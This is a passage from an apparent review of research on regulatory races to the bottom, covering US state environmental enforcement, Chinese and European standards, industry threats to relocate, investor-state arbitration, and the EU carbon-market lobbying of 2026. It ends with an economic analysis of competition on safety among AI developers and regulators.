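Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet published the first of these tests in 2002. For 48 states between 1977 and 1994, they compared what plants spent on pollution control with the amount expected from the state's mix of industries. States followed only neighbors that were stricter, which is a race to the top. In a companion paper, they found that California had no special influence on other states. That fits Swire's point that the California effect mostly does not hold for factories.

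Their measure, though, records what companies spent rather than what regulators did. A company that installs the same equipment at all its plants would make one state appear to be following another.

Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the opposite pattern. Woods counted the violations and shutdown orders that 23 states issued to surface mines between 1987 and 1999, relative to the number of mines. States that had been stricter than their rivals cut back enforcement, while states that had been laxer did not respond. If the strict states had only been returning to normal after an unusual year, states with unusually little enforcement should have returned to normal too, but Woods found no sign of that.

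Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste law from 1985 to 2000. When rivals changed their enforcement by 10 percent, a state changed its own by 5 to 15 percent in the same direction. The top of that range cannot describe a lasting pattern, because if every state answered a 10 percent cut with a 15 percent cut, each round of cuts would be larger than the last and soon there would be hardly any enforcement left. Konisky found that states imitated both laxer and stricter rivals rather than racing to the bottom.

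In the conference paper, Konisky tested whether the average result concealed a race to the bottom among the most vulnerable states. States with small or slow-growing economies, mobile industries or a lot of pollution per worker should be the most tempted to relax regulation. He found modest evidence that states with small economies responded more to their rivals, but the other traits made little difference. In several cases, only the least vulnerable states responded.

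Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (2026), examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and found the asymmetry that the theory predicts. The asymmetry in mining enforcement was stronger under Republican presidents.

| Study | What it measured | Period | Whom states followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Plants' pollution control costs | 1977–1994 | Stricter neighbors |
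| Woods | Mining enforcement | 1987–1999 | Laxer rivals |
| Konisky | Air, water and waste enforcement | 1985–2000 | Both |
| Konisky and Woods | Mining and air enforcement | 35 years | Mainly laxer rivals |

### What changed between 2007 and 2026

Woods had found the same result for mining twenty years earlier, so it is not a change. Woods and Konisky probably disagreed at first because they studied different industries, since their data covered nearly the same years. States can race to loosen mining rules even though coal seams cannot move, because a company can choose where to open its next mine. Coal from neighboring states also often competes for the same customers, so a state's mines may lose sales if inspectors next door are more lenient.

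The air pollution result is the new one, and one possible reason is that Konisky and Woods had more data. Their 35 years of records from 48 states give 1,680 observations, while 16 years give only 768. A test for asymmetry divides these observations between states with laxer rivals and states with stricter ones, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected in the shorter record.

States may also have changed their behavior after 2000. Running the 2026 test separately on the earlier and later years would show whether they did.

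Politics is a weaker explanation for the change. Republican administrations may supervise states less closely, which would leave more room for a race, but Republicans held the presidency for half of the years that Konisky first studied. The effect of the president's party also appeared only in mining. Levinson had earlier looked for a similar effect after 1981, when the Reagan administration gave states more environmental authority. Millimet reports that states followed one another about as closely before that shift as after it.

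The evidence for a race to the bottom is fairly strong in mining, where two studies with records of different lengths support it. For air pollution, the evidence is one study that contradicts an earlier one, and there is still no sign of a race in water and hazardous waste enforcement.

### Laws that forbid stricter rules

Many states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. These laws turn the federal minimum into a maximum, the effect described in the title of *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026).

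Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, used the timing and breadth of these laws to test for competition. The laws spread as states that shared a border competed over policy and a wider group of economic peers competed over costs. They are useful evidence because they are easier to observe than inspectors' effort and because they commit a state to the minimum even if its rivals tighten their rules.

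Competition is still hard to distinguish from shared politics. Neighboring states often elect similar legislatures, which may pass similar laws because their members dislike regulation. If voters elected them partly for that view, the laws reflect what voters wanted.

Some states go beyond the federal minimum, which no state would do in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 1998 survey by Matthew Potoski, 11 of 38 states said that at least one of their air quality standards was stricter than the EPA's, and eight had stricter rules for new plants. Howard Chang, Hilary Sigman and Leah Traub found similar evidence among states that asked to run federal water and waste programs themselves. States whose members of Congress had greener voting records took over sooner, and the three researchers inferred that these states wanted the authority in order to be stricter.

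### Why officials copy their neighbors

Millimet lists three reasons why one government's policy might follow another's. They may be competing for industry. Pollution may cross the border, so that one state's rules affect which rules are worthwhile in the other. Or voters may judge their officials by comparing them with those next door, which economists call yardstick competition. All three produce a positive δ, so the basic test cannot distinguish between them.

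Taxes on hazardous waste are a rare case in which the reason governments follow their rivals is visible. Levinson studied state taxes from 1989 to 1995. At first, a state could charge more for waste from elsewhere, so it could keep its neighbors' waste out without raising the tax on its own companies. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a state had to charge the same for both. After that, states' taxes began to follow their neighbors' closely, because a state that kept its tax low while its neighbors raised theirs could expect to receive their waste. The fear of attracting waste probably pushed taxes up.

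The 80 regulators Engel surveyed in 1996 reported concessions to industry, but on average they also agreed strongly that their standards should be about as strict as their neighbors'. That view fits yardstick competition at least as well as competition for factories. Engel thought officials were responding to political pressure to accommodate industry, even where doing so made little economic sense.

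Konisky sent a larger survey to 1,459 senior managers in state agencies in 2005, and about a third replied. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* concludes that the managers were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. More than 60 percent said other states' actions influenced their own, although only a little over 10 percent called the effect significant. More than 70 percent thought environmental rules were fairly or very important to where companies locate, but they ranked labor, transport, taxes, markets and raw materials higher.

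Almost 60 percent of the managers said that concern for industry had been important in discouraging a stricter standard, while only a little over 25 percent said it had been important in allowing more pollution. Competition may therefore hold back new rules more often than it weakens existing ones. In that case, counting only repeals would miss most of its effect.

Governments may also respond to a rival's policy in one area by changing their own policy in another. Fredriksson, Millimet and John List found that states lowered their pollution standards when neighbors raised public spending. That supports Revesz's argument that a federal pollution rule may only shift the competition to other policies.

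### Chinese provinces and cities

China's central government writes national environmental laws and leaves much of the enforcement to local officials. *Strategic Interactions in Environmental Regulation Enforcement* applied the American test to Chinese provinces. Provinces responded to one another, particularly to those with similar industries, which are most likely to compete for the same factories. But they did not respond more to laxer rivals than to stricter ones. The way China divides taxes and spending between levels of government probably strengthened the interaction.

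Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from the theory of yardstick competition in *Strategic Interactions in Environmental Regulation* and found that cities relaxed enforcement when neighboring cities did. Cities copied each other less when environmental results counted for more in officials' performance appraisals. This does not rule out competition for factories as the only cause, because the appraisals may well have changed what officials were willing to give up for a factory. But it suggests that giving environmental results more weight in appraisals could reduce the copying without any agreement between cities.

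### Standards in Europe

Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (2011), counted changes in the written rules for 17 environmental policies in 24 countries, mostly European, from 1970 to 2005. The policies included limits on lead in gasoline, sulfur from power plants and metals in factory wastewater. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter, including cases where a country set its first standard, and 53 made them looser.

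Most of the 53 apparent relaxations have explanations other than a race to the bottom. Sixteen came from countries switching to a different test for car exhaust, which raised the numerical limit without relaxing the requirement. Others came from Eastern Europe, where communist-era governments had set extremely strict limits and ignored them. In the 1990s their successors replaced some of these with looser limits that factories could meet, which probably protected rivers better. Germany did relax some ambitious recycling targets.

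The tightening could be due to joint rules rather than an absence of competition. Countries in the European Union tightened more often than others, and once the EU sets a minimum, its members cannot adopt weaker rules. A race to the bottom should be easier to detect in the five limits on factory wastewater, because the EU had not harmonized them and they raise production costs directly. Even so, 110 of 133 changes to these limits made them stricter. Countries that traded more did not tighten significantly less often, although they were more exposed to foreign competition.

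Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that the threat of competition may have led to the joint rules. A company that faces a strict national standard would prefer its foreign rivals to face it too, and a common rule works like a cartel that nobody can legally leave. In the 1980s a large German carmaker, which had better technology than its rivals but did not want to bear the cost alone, proposed to its government that catalytic converters become the norm, provided the rule applied across Europe. This one example is weak evidence, and there were other reasons for common rules, such as pollution that crosses borders and the convenience of selling one model of car everywhere.

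These counts cover written limits, whereas the American studies mostly cover enforcement. A country can tighten its laws while inspecting less, as the Eastern European limits show, so governments could be racing to the bottom on enforcement even as written standards steadily rise.

### Whether the rules are weaker than residents want

None of these tests compares the rules with what residents want, so they cannot assess Revesz's point that relaxing a rule may do no harm. Counting upward and downward changes would also miss the harm competition does if every state tightens its rules, but more slowly than its residents want because it is watching the others.

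John List and Shelby Gerking found no evidence that emissions got worse after the states gained more authority in the early 1980s, under Reagan. Levinson argued that such findings do not settle whether competition made the rules too lax, because they show only whether emissions rose or fell.

Limited evidence about what Americans wanted comes from a national election survey. From 1996 to 2000, it asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1, for much tougher environmental regulation of business, to 7, for the view that existing rules were already too burdensome. The average answer was 3.23, slightly on the side of tougher rules. That is consistent with regulation being somewhat too weak, but the question left out what tougher rules would cost, and a national average hides differences between states. Lobbying could also have kept the rules weak without any competition between states.

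A better test would measure the gap between what residents want and what their state enforces, and check whether it is widest where industry can leave most easily. Konisky found that states with mobile industries did not follow their rivals more closely than other states did, which is some reason to doubt that the gap would be widest there.

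## Threats to leave and regulatory chill

Swire suggested that officials' beliefs about whether firms would move matter more than whether the firms actually would. If so, a company may be able to get a weaker rule just by threatening to leave.

### Why an empty threat can work

Only the company knows what a rule would cost it and what it would lose by leaving. Suppose a government plans a rule with health benefits worth €20 million, and the owner of a factory worth €100 million to the region says it will close if the rule passes. If officials put the chance of closure at 10 percent, the expected loss is €10 million and they should go ahead, but at 30 percent it is €30 million and they should drop the rule.

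Officials learn little from an owner's threat to leave. Owners lose nothing by making it, and those who would stay gain as much from a weaker rule as those who would leave, so both make the same threat. If officials drop the rule, the factory stays and nobody learns whether the owner was bluffing. If they keep the rule and the factory closes, voters may blame them even if it was about to close anyway.

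A company's threat to leave is more believable if it has already spent money on moving, for example by buying land abroad. Most governments make concessions without waiting for such spending. Nearly all the European countries that introduced carbon taxes from the 1990s onward gave rebates or exemptions to companies that use a lot of energy.

### What managers said about leaving

In *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) tried to find out how many companies would really leave. In 2009 their interviewers telephoned managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries and asked whether a carbon price would force the company to move production elsewhere or close if it got no free permits. They scored each answer from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning a loss of at least 10 percent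 of production or jobs.

Companies in the EU's carbon market averaged 2.14. Glass, cement, and iron and steel were among the most vulnerable industries, but no industry's average company expected to close and leave Europe.

The interviewers also asked how the answer would change if free permits covered 80 percent of the company's emissions. For most companies it would not change at all. The size of this change matters more for policy than the average score. Suppose a bakery has a 1 percent chance of leaving, and a foundry and a glassworks of the same size each have a 55 percent chance. Free permits would cut the glassworks' chance to 10 percent and make no difference to the other two. A government that wants to save jobs should give free permits only to the glassworks, even though the foundry is just as likely to leave without them.

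Under the EU's rules for 2013 onward, free permits would cover 52.3 percent of emissions. Martin and colleagues calculated that governments could have kept the risk to jobs the same with free permits for only 1.6 percent of emissions, by giving them to the companies whose decisions they would change. Keeping the risk of carbon leakage the same would have taken 13 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the figures could be as high as 7 and 22 percent, both far below the EU's 52.3 percent.

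No government could have fully matched this result, because it would have needed to know what each company would do, and managers who knew that permits depended on their answers would have exaggerated. Martin and colleagues therefore tried a simple rule based on a company's past emissions and number of employees. With the same number of free permits, the rule cut the share of jobs at risk from 6.9 to 4.6 percent, but it did not reduce the risk of leakage.

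The EU's test for free permits counted an industry as at risk of relocating if its carbon costs were high or if it traded heavily with countries outside the EU. Companies with high carbon costs reported more risk of leaving, but companies in heavily traded industries did not, and most industries that passed the test did so on trade alone. Selling permits to the heavily traded industries with low carbon costs would have raised about €3 billion a year at €30 per permit, without significantly increasing the risk of relocation.

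Managers may have exaggerated in these interviews too, but then the true risk would be even smaller. The scores also fit what companies did. When energy became more expensive at home than abroad, companies in high-scoring industries cut more jobs or added fewer than those in other industries. A bigger uncertainty is how to turn a score into a probability. Martin and colleagues assumed that a score of 3 meant a 10 percent chance of leaving and a score of 4 meant a 55 percent chance. Permits also cost far less in 2009 than they do now, so some managers who expected to stay might answer differently today.

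### Forecast costs and actual costs

Companies usually support a threat to leave with a forecast of what the rule will cost. In 1974 the American plastics industry warned that a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, could destroy as many as 2.2 million jobs. Manufacturers met the limit within a few years, and the industry kept growing. Before Congress created a market in sulfur dioxide permits in 1990, some industry forecasts of the permit price were as high as $1,500 a ton, but in 1997 a permit cost about $100.

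Neither case proves that the companies were lying. Forecasters tend to assume that everyone will use existing technology, but a rule gives engineers a reason to find something cheaper. Luck also helped, since cheaper rail freight brought low-sulfur coal from Wyoming to Midwestern power stations, which would have lowered the cost of cutting sulfur whatever Congress did.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the forecasts that were badly wrong. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecast and actual costs more systematically for more than two dozen rules, most of them American. Forecasts of a rule's total cost were too high more often than too low, but much of the error arose because the rules cut less pollution than regulators expected. If a rule costs half as much as forecast because half the plants ignored it, the forecast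 cost per unit of pollution removed may still have been right. Forecasts of that unit cost were too high about as often as too low, except for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where they were consistently too high.

These were mostly regulators' forecasts, and companies have more reason to exaggerate. The comparison also leaves out rules that governments abandoned because of frightening forecasts, since a rule that never took effect has no actual cost to compare. It therefore misses the cases in which a false threat would have worked.

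### The 2026 campaign against Europe's carbon price

On February 11, 2026, industry leaders met the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and several heads of government in Antwerp. In a letter to EU leaders that day, the chemical industry's main lobby group, Cefic (2026), reported that plant closures had risen sixfold since 2022 and had removed about 9 percent of the EU's capacity and 20,000 jobs. *European chemical giants plot to weaken EU’s flagship climate policy* (Weizman, 2026) describes the industry's pitch that it could be dead within a decade if the EU tightened its carbon market as planned.

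The closures were real, but the carbon price probably did not cause most of them. The industry also faced expensive energy, Chinese competition and weak demand. Free permits covered on average 85 percent of emissions before 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in S&P Global's *Europe's carbon market reckoning arrives as industry sounds alarm* (2026). Cefic said that planned cuts in free permits would cost chemical companies several hundred million euros a year, which is about 0.1 percent of the industry's sales of more than €600 billion. The burden on a fertilizer plant would be much heavier than that average, and the carbon price also raises electricity prices.

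INEOS's *Europe's chemical industry faces unsurvivable conditions without urgent action* quotes the chemical company's chairman, Jim Ratcliffe, as saying, "Europe hasn’t cut emissions, it has exported them." That was not true of the French factories in the carbon market's first eight years, which cut emissions without producing less. It may be partly true of the recent closures, which the studies of those factories are too old to cover.

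Lawmakers also could not easily tell which companies were asking. The organizers presented a petition for lower carbon costs on behalf of about 1,350 signatories of an earlier declaration, which had not mentioned carbon costs. Politico contacted 20 of the companies for *Big EU lobby groups exaggerated industry support for attack on carbon price* (2026). Twelve replied, and seven said they did not support the petition. The seven included the cement maker Holcim and the fertilizer company Yara, both of which would be natural candidates for leaving. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal supported the petition but said it was not asking for a lower carbon price.

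Von der Leyen called for lower energy and carbon costs on the day of the summit, according to Argus Media's *EU leaders, CEOs mull ETS, CBAM changes* (2026). In March, ten countries, including Italy and Poland, told the Commission that the carbon market was an "existential risk" for key industries. S&P Global reports that the price of a permit was near €93 in mid-January and fell by almost €30 by March, while leaders of large EU economies criticized climate rules. The price had recovered to about €80 by July. But although no law had changed, a company deciding in March whether to buy a cleaner furnace would have had much less reason to do so.

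The Commission proposed its reforms on July 17, and Dwyer (2026) sets out the details in *Q&A*. The table compares the chemical industry's main requests with what it had obtained by early December.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Freeze the benchmarks that determine free permits | Benchmarks still fall, but Parliament backed looser ones for heat and fuel, worth about €6 billion through 2030 |
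| Keep free permits for longer, without conditions | Commission proposed ending them in 2038 instead of 2034, with conditions |
| Lower the limit on emissions more slowly | Commission proposed cuts of 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, compared with 4.4% just before |
| Stop canceling surplus permits | Governments agreed to seek changes to the rules for canceling them |
| Return all the revenue to industry | Commission proposed that governments spend half on cutting emissions in the sectors covered |

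The proposal for extra free permits advanced fastest. In June, governments approved lower benchmarks in return for the promise of a separate, more generous proposal for some of them, as Carbon Pulse's *EU states back updated free allocation benchmarks* (2026) reports. Parliament backed that proposal on October 22 by 474 votes to 82, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*.

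The slower cuts matter more for the climate. The environmental group WWF estimated that the July proposals would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, and Michael Bloss, a Green member of Parliament, put the figure at 1.4 billion. Both oppose the plan. The Commission says the plan still fits the EU's target of cutting emissions to 90 percent below the 1990 level by 2040.

Industry did not get everything it wanted, and the Commission refused Italy's request to suspend the whole system. From 2031, 80 percent of free permits would go to companies that submit plans to invest in cleaner production in the EU, and the other 20 percent to companies that prove they have carried out such plans. A company that moved its operations out of the EU would have to return permits it had received under these provisions, according to ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets. Such a condition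 helps with the problem of bluffing, because the permits are worth less to a company that plans to leave than to one that plans to stay. Cefic's president had rejected investment conditions before the proposal came out.

Other businesses lobbied in the opposite direction. Eurelectric's *In support of a predictable and meaningful Emissions Trading System* (2026), a letter from business and investor groups, argued that companies needed a stable carbon price to justify investing in clean energy. The larger reforms are not yet law. They survived a key vote on December 7 but still faced a center-right rebellion, according to Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026).

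### Threats to sue

The owner of an oil field cannot threaten to move it abroad, but may be able to threaten to sue the government. Thousands of investment treaties let a company from one country bring a claim against the government of another before a private tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, in a process called investor-state arbitration. A tribunal generally cannot strike down a law, but it can order the government to pay for the company's losses, sometimes including profits the company expected to make. Regulatory chill happens when a government drops or delays a rule because it fears such a claim or fears that companies will leave.

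In 1997 Canada banned imports of MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. Its American maker, Ethyl Corporation, claimed $251 million under NAFTA. The next year Canada lifted the ban, paid Ethyl about $13 million and said it had no evidence that MMT was harmful at low levels. Canada was also under pressure from a Canadian panel, which had ruled against the ban in a case brought by the province of Alberta. The evidence of harm was also too weak for the government to ban MMT under its main environmental law, so it had restricted trade instead.

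Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned power company, sued Germany twice under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2009 it claimed €1.4 billion because Hamburg had limited how much river water its new Moorburg coal plant could use for cooling. Germany settled, and the city relaxed the limits. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that Germany had approved the plant without properly assessing the harm to protected fish. Vattenfall later claimed more than €4 billion over Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall about €1.4 billion but still closed the plants. German courts had already ruled that the power companies deserved some compensation, so Germany would probably have paid something without the treaty.

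Italy banned new oil and gas drilling near its coast in 2015, which stopped a project by the British company Rockhopper. Italy kept the ban throughout the dispute that followed, but in 2022 a tribunal awarded Rockhopper €190 million plus interest, several times what the company had spent. A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed a past criminal case, so Rockhopper can bring the claim again.

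Requiring governments to compensate companies under a treaty can be justified, because it makes them weigh a company's loss against the benefit to the public. But the arrangement is one-sided, since residents harmed by a rule that is too weak cannot bring a claim under the same treaty.

### How much chill there is

The clearest evidence of regulatory chill comes from tobacco. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would require plain cigarette packs, but would wait while Philip Morris pursued a claim against Australia over a similar law. Philip Morris lost in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law the following year. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials in Ontario and concluded in 2016 that trade and investment treaties had led ministries to change how they vetted new rules.

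Christine Côté, who studied Canadian health, safety and environmental regulators for a 2014 doctoral thesis, found little sign that the treaties held them back. Many rules survive a claim, as Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes and Germany's nuclear phase-out did, but surviving rules are a poor measure of chill because a rule that officials never proposed leaves no record. Officials may not even know that a lawyer advised against a rule before it reached them. It is also hard to separate the effect of fearing a tribunal from that of fearing the country's own courts, or from the effect of lobbying by the same company.

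Several governments have responded to this risk by leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy and under which Vattenfall and Rockhopper sued. Italy left in 2016, France, Germany and Poland in 2023, and Britain and the EU itself in 2025, with several of them citing climate policy. The treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves, so Rockhopper could still file its claim a year after Italy had left. EU countries have agreed that this rule does not apply between them, but a Japanese company that invested in an EU power plant before the EU left can still threaten to sue until 2045.

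## Competition among AI developers and AI regulators

Steelmakers and chemical companies warn governments that strict rules will cause them to lose business to foreign rivals. Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments that regulate it, now similarly argue that whoever spends time on safety will lose to someone who does not. Safety work includes testing whether a system could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers intend. Much of the benefit of this work, like that of clean air, goes to people who do not pay for it.

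### A race that rewards risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) puts the argument into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

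Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

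s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same values, the chance is 80 percent. If there are two teams but they mind each other's success only half as much (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety. Information can make the race more dangerous. In the first example, if each team knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

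A disaster ruins the team that causes it, but at e = 1 the team considers losing just as bad, so it takes the risk. The model assumes that safety lowers a team's chance of winning, because it subtracts safety from capability to get the team's score. If careful work also made a product more reliable and easier to sell, a careful team might win.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, players took about as many risks when the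 maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In further analysis, the researchers found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. They were more likely to switch back to safe development when their opponent chose it. This resembles the imitation in both directions that Konisky first found among American states more than a race to the bottom. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their hypotheses had failed, and such searches can find patterns by chance.

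### The case for dropping the rules

Applied to governments, the argument holds that a country should relax safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and gives examples from the United States and China. At a 2025 summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

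Abiri replies that the sacrifice makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules significantly slow developers, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

On the first point, Abiri cites a ranking based on users' comparisons of AI systems, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. American companies' lead was still short in November 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

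A short lead could still matter if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader might then pull further ahead. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, but argues that it does not.

Abiri claims that regulation often speeds up innovation, drawing on Porter and van der Linde's work on environmental regulation. The environmental evidence supports a weaker claim, that strict rules usually do little harm to competitiveness but the gains they bring firms do not generally cover the cost of compliance. The weaker claim is enough for Abiri's argument, since a rule that costs firms little can be worth having even if it does not speed up innovation.

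The rapid spread of AI also limits what a country can achieve by regulating alone. If foreign developers can match a dangerous capability within months, strict domestic rules delay it only briefly, much as higher emissions from foreign steelworks can offset a local cut in carbon dioxide.

### What developers have done

AI companies publish frameworks describing the safeguards they will apply to dangerous models, and some have made these safeguards depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and say so publicly. Anthropic had a similar provision at the time. Google DeepMind wrote that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. These positions resemble that of the German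 carmaker that wanted catalytic converters to become standard as long as its competitors had to fit them too.

Many people inside AI companies believe that competition discourages restraint. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Like the surveys of state regulators, the statement is good evidence of what insiders believe but weaker evidence of what would happen to a company that slowed down.

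Anthropic provided a partial test in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks for its next model. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect the finished model from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

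The delay probably slowed Anthropic's progress by much less than six weeks, because its other research continued. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. The group estimates that keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

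Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though other news may have contributed. But a delay that costs a company little is weak evidence of what a costly one would do, just as European companies' behavior when carbon permits were cheap and mostly free is weak evidence of what they would do at €82 a tonne. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company has given up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between two rounds of training.

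Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that OpenAI also had to slow down by about as much that autumn because of safety problems. Neither case shows what would happen to a company that stayed behind for a year.

Amodei thinks careful companies can also lead others to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. This is one executive's flattering account of his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. Copper buyers get the same metal however the smelter treats its smoke, whereas AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care how their employer behaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,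 objects that a company staying in front to set a good example also makes everyone else go faster.

### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much one company's restraint would help. Gan models three companies competing while AI is taking over AI research. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

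A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard, Gan's measure of accumulated risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the formula gives about 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, each company's neglect of the harm to its two rivals for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. If one rule bound all three companies, a delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because they would all arrive together and their odds would not change.

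| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three companies race | 75% |
| One company slows to the level of the common rule | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three | 6% |

One company acting alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down too, cutting the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent, an effect known in carbon markets as negative leakage. If the prize is small compared with what each company would keep anyway, though, rivals respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

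The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would race at an assumed speed. The model therefore shows the consequences of a race but is not evidence that one is happening.

### What governments have done

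In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still being drafted. Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI stayed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, beyond their planned start in August 2026. This was partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A government with no foreign competitors might have proposed the same delay, just as it might have granted the exemptions that American copper smelters got.

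EU countries can also compete with each other under the EU AI Act. Each must set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, finds that countries are moving early on sandboxes partly to attract AI businesses, and warns that companies may shop around for the most convenient regulator if national regulators interpret the Act differently. The sandboxes cannot relax the law, so any competition would probably be over interpretation and enforcement, as it is among American states that enforce federal pollution law.

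In the United States, the states have led on AI regulation, and the main dispute is whether Congress should stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but Congress did not enact it. Supporters of the ban thought the states were too strict and argued that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban would not have put any federal safety rules in place of the state ones. In the 1970s, by contrast, Congress set minimum standards for pollution because many people thought the states were too lax.

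Amodei wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for the most advanced models, but would let Congress override the states on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and labels on AI-made content.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

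Gan's model suggests that competition could undo part of the benefit of spending more on safety. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, each would also spend more on capabilities, because racing would be less dangerous. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but adding a common limit on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. Revesz similarly argued that a federal pollution standard may push states to compete over something else. Gan leaves out how well the monitoring and audits would work.

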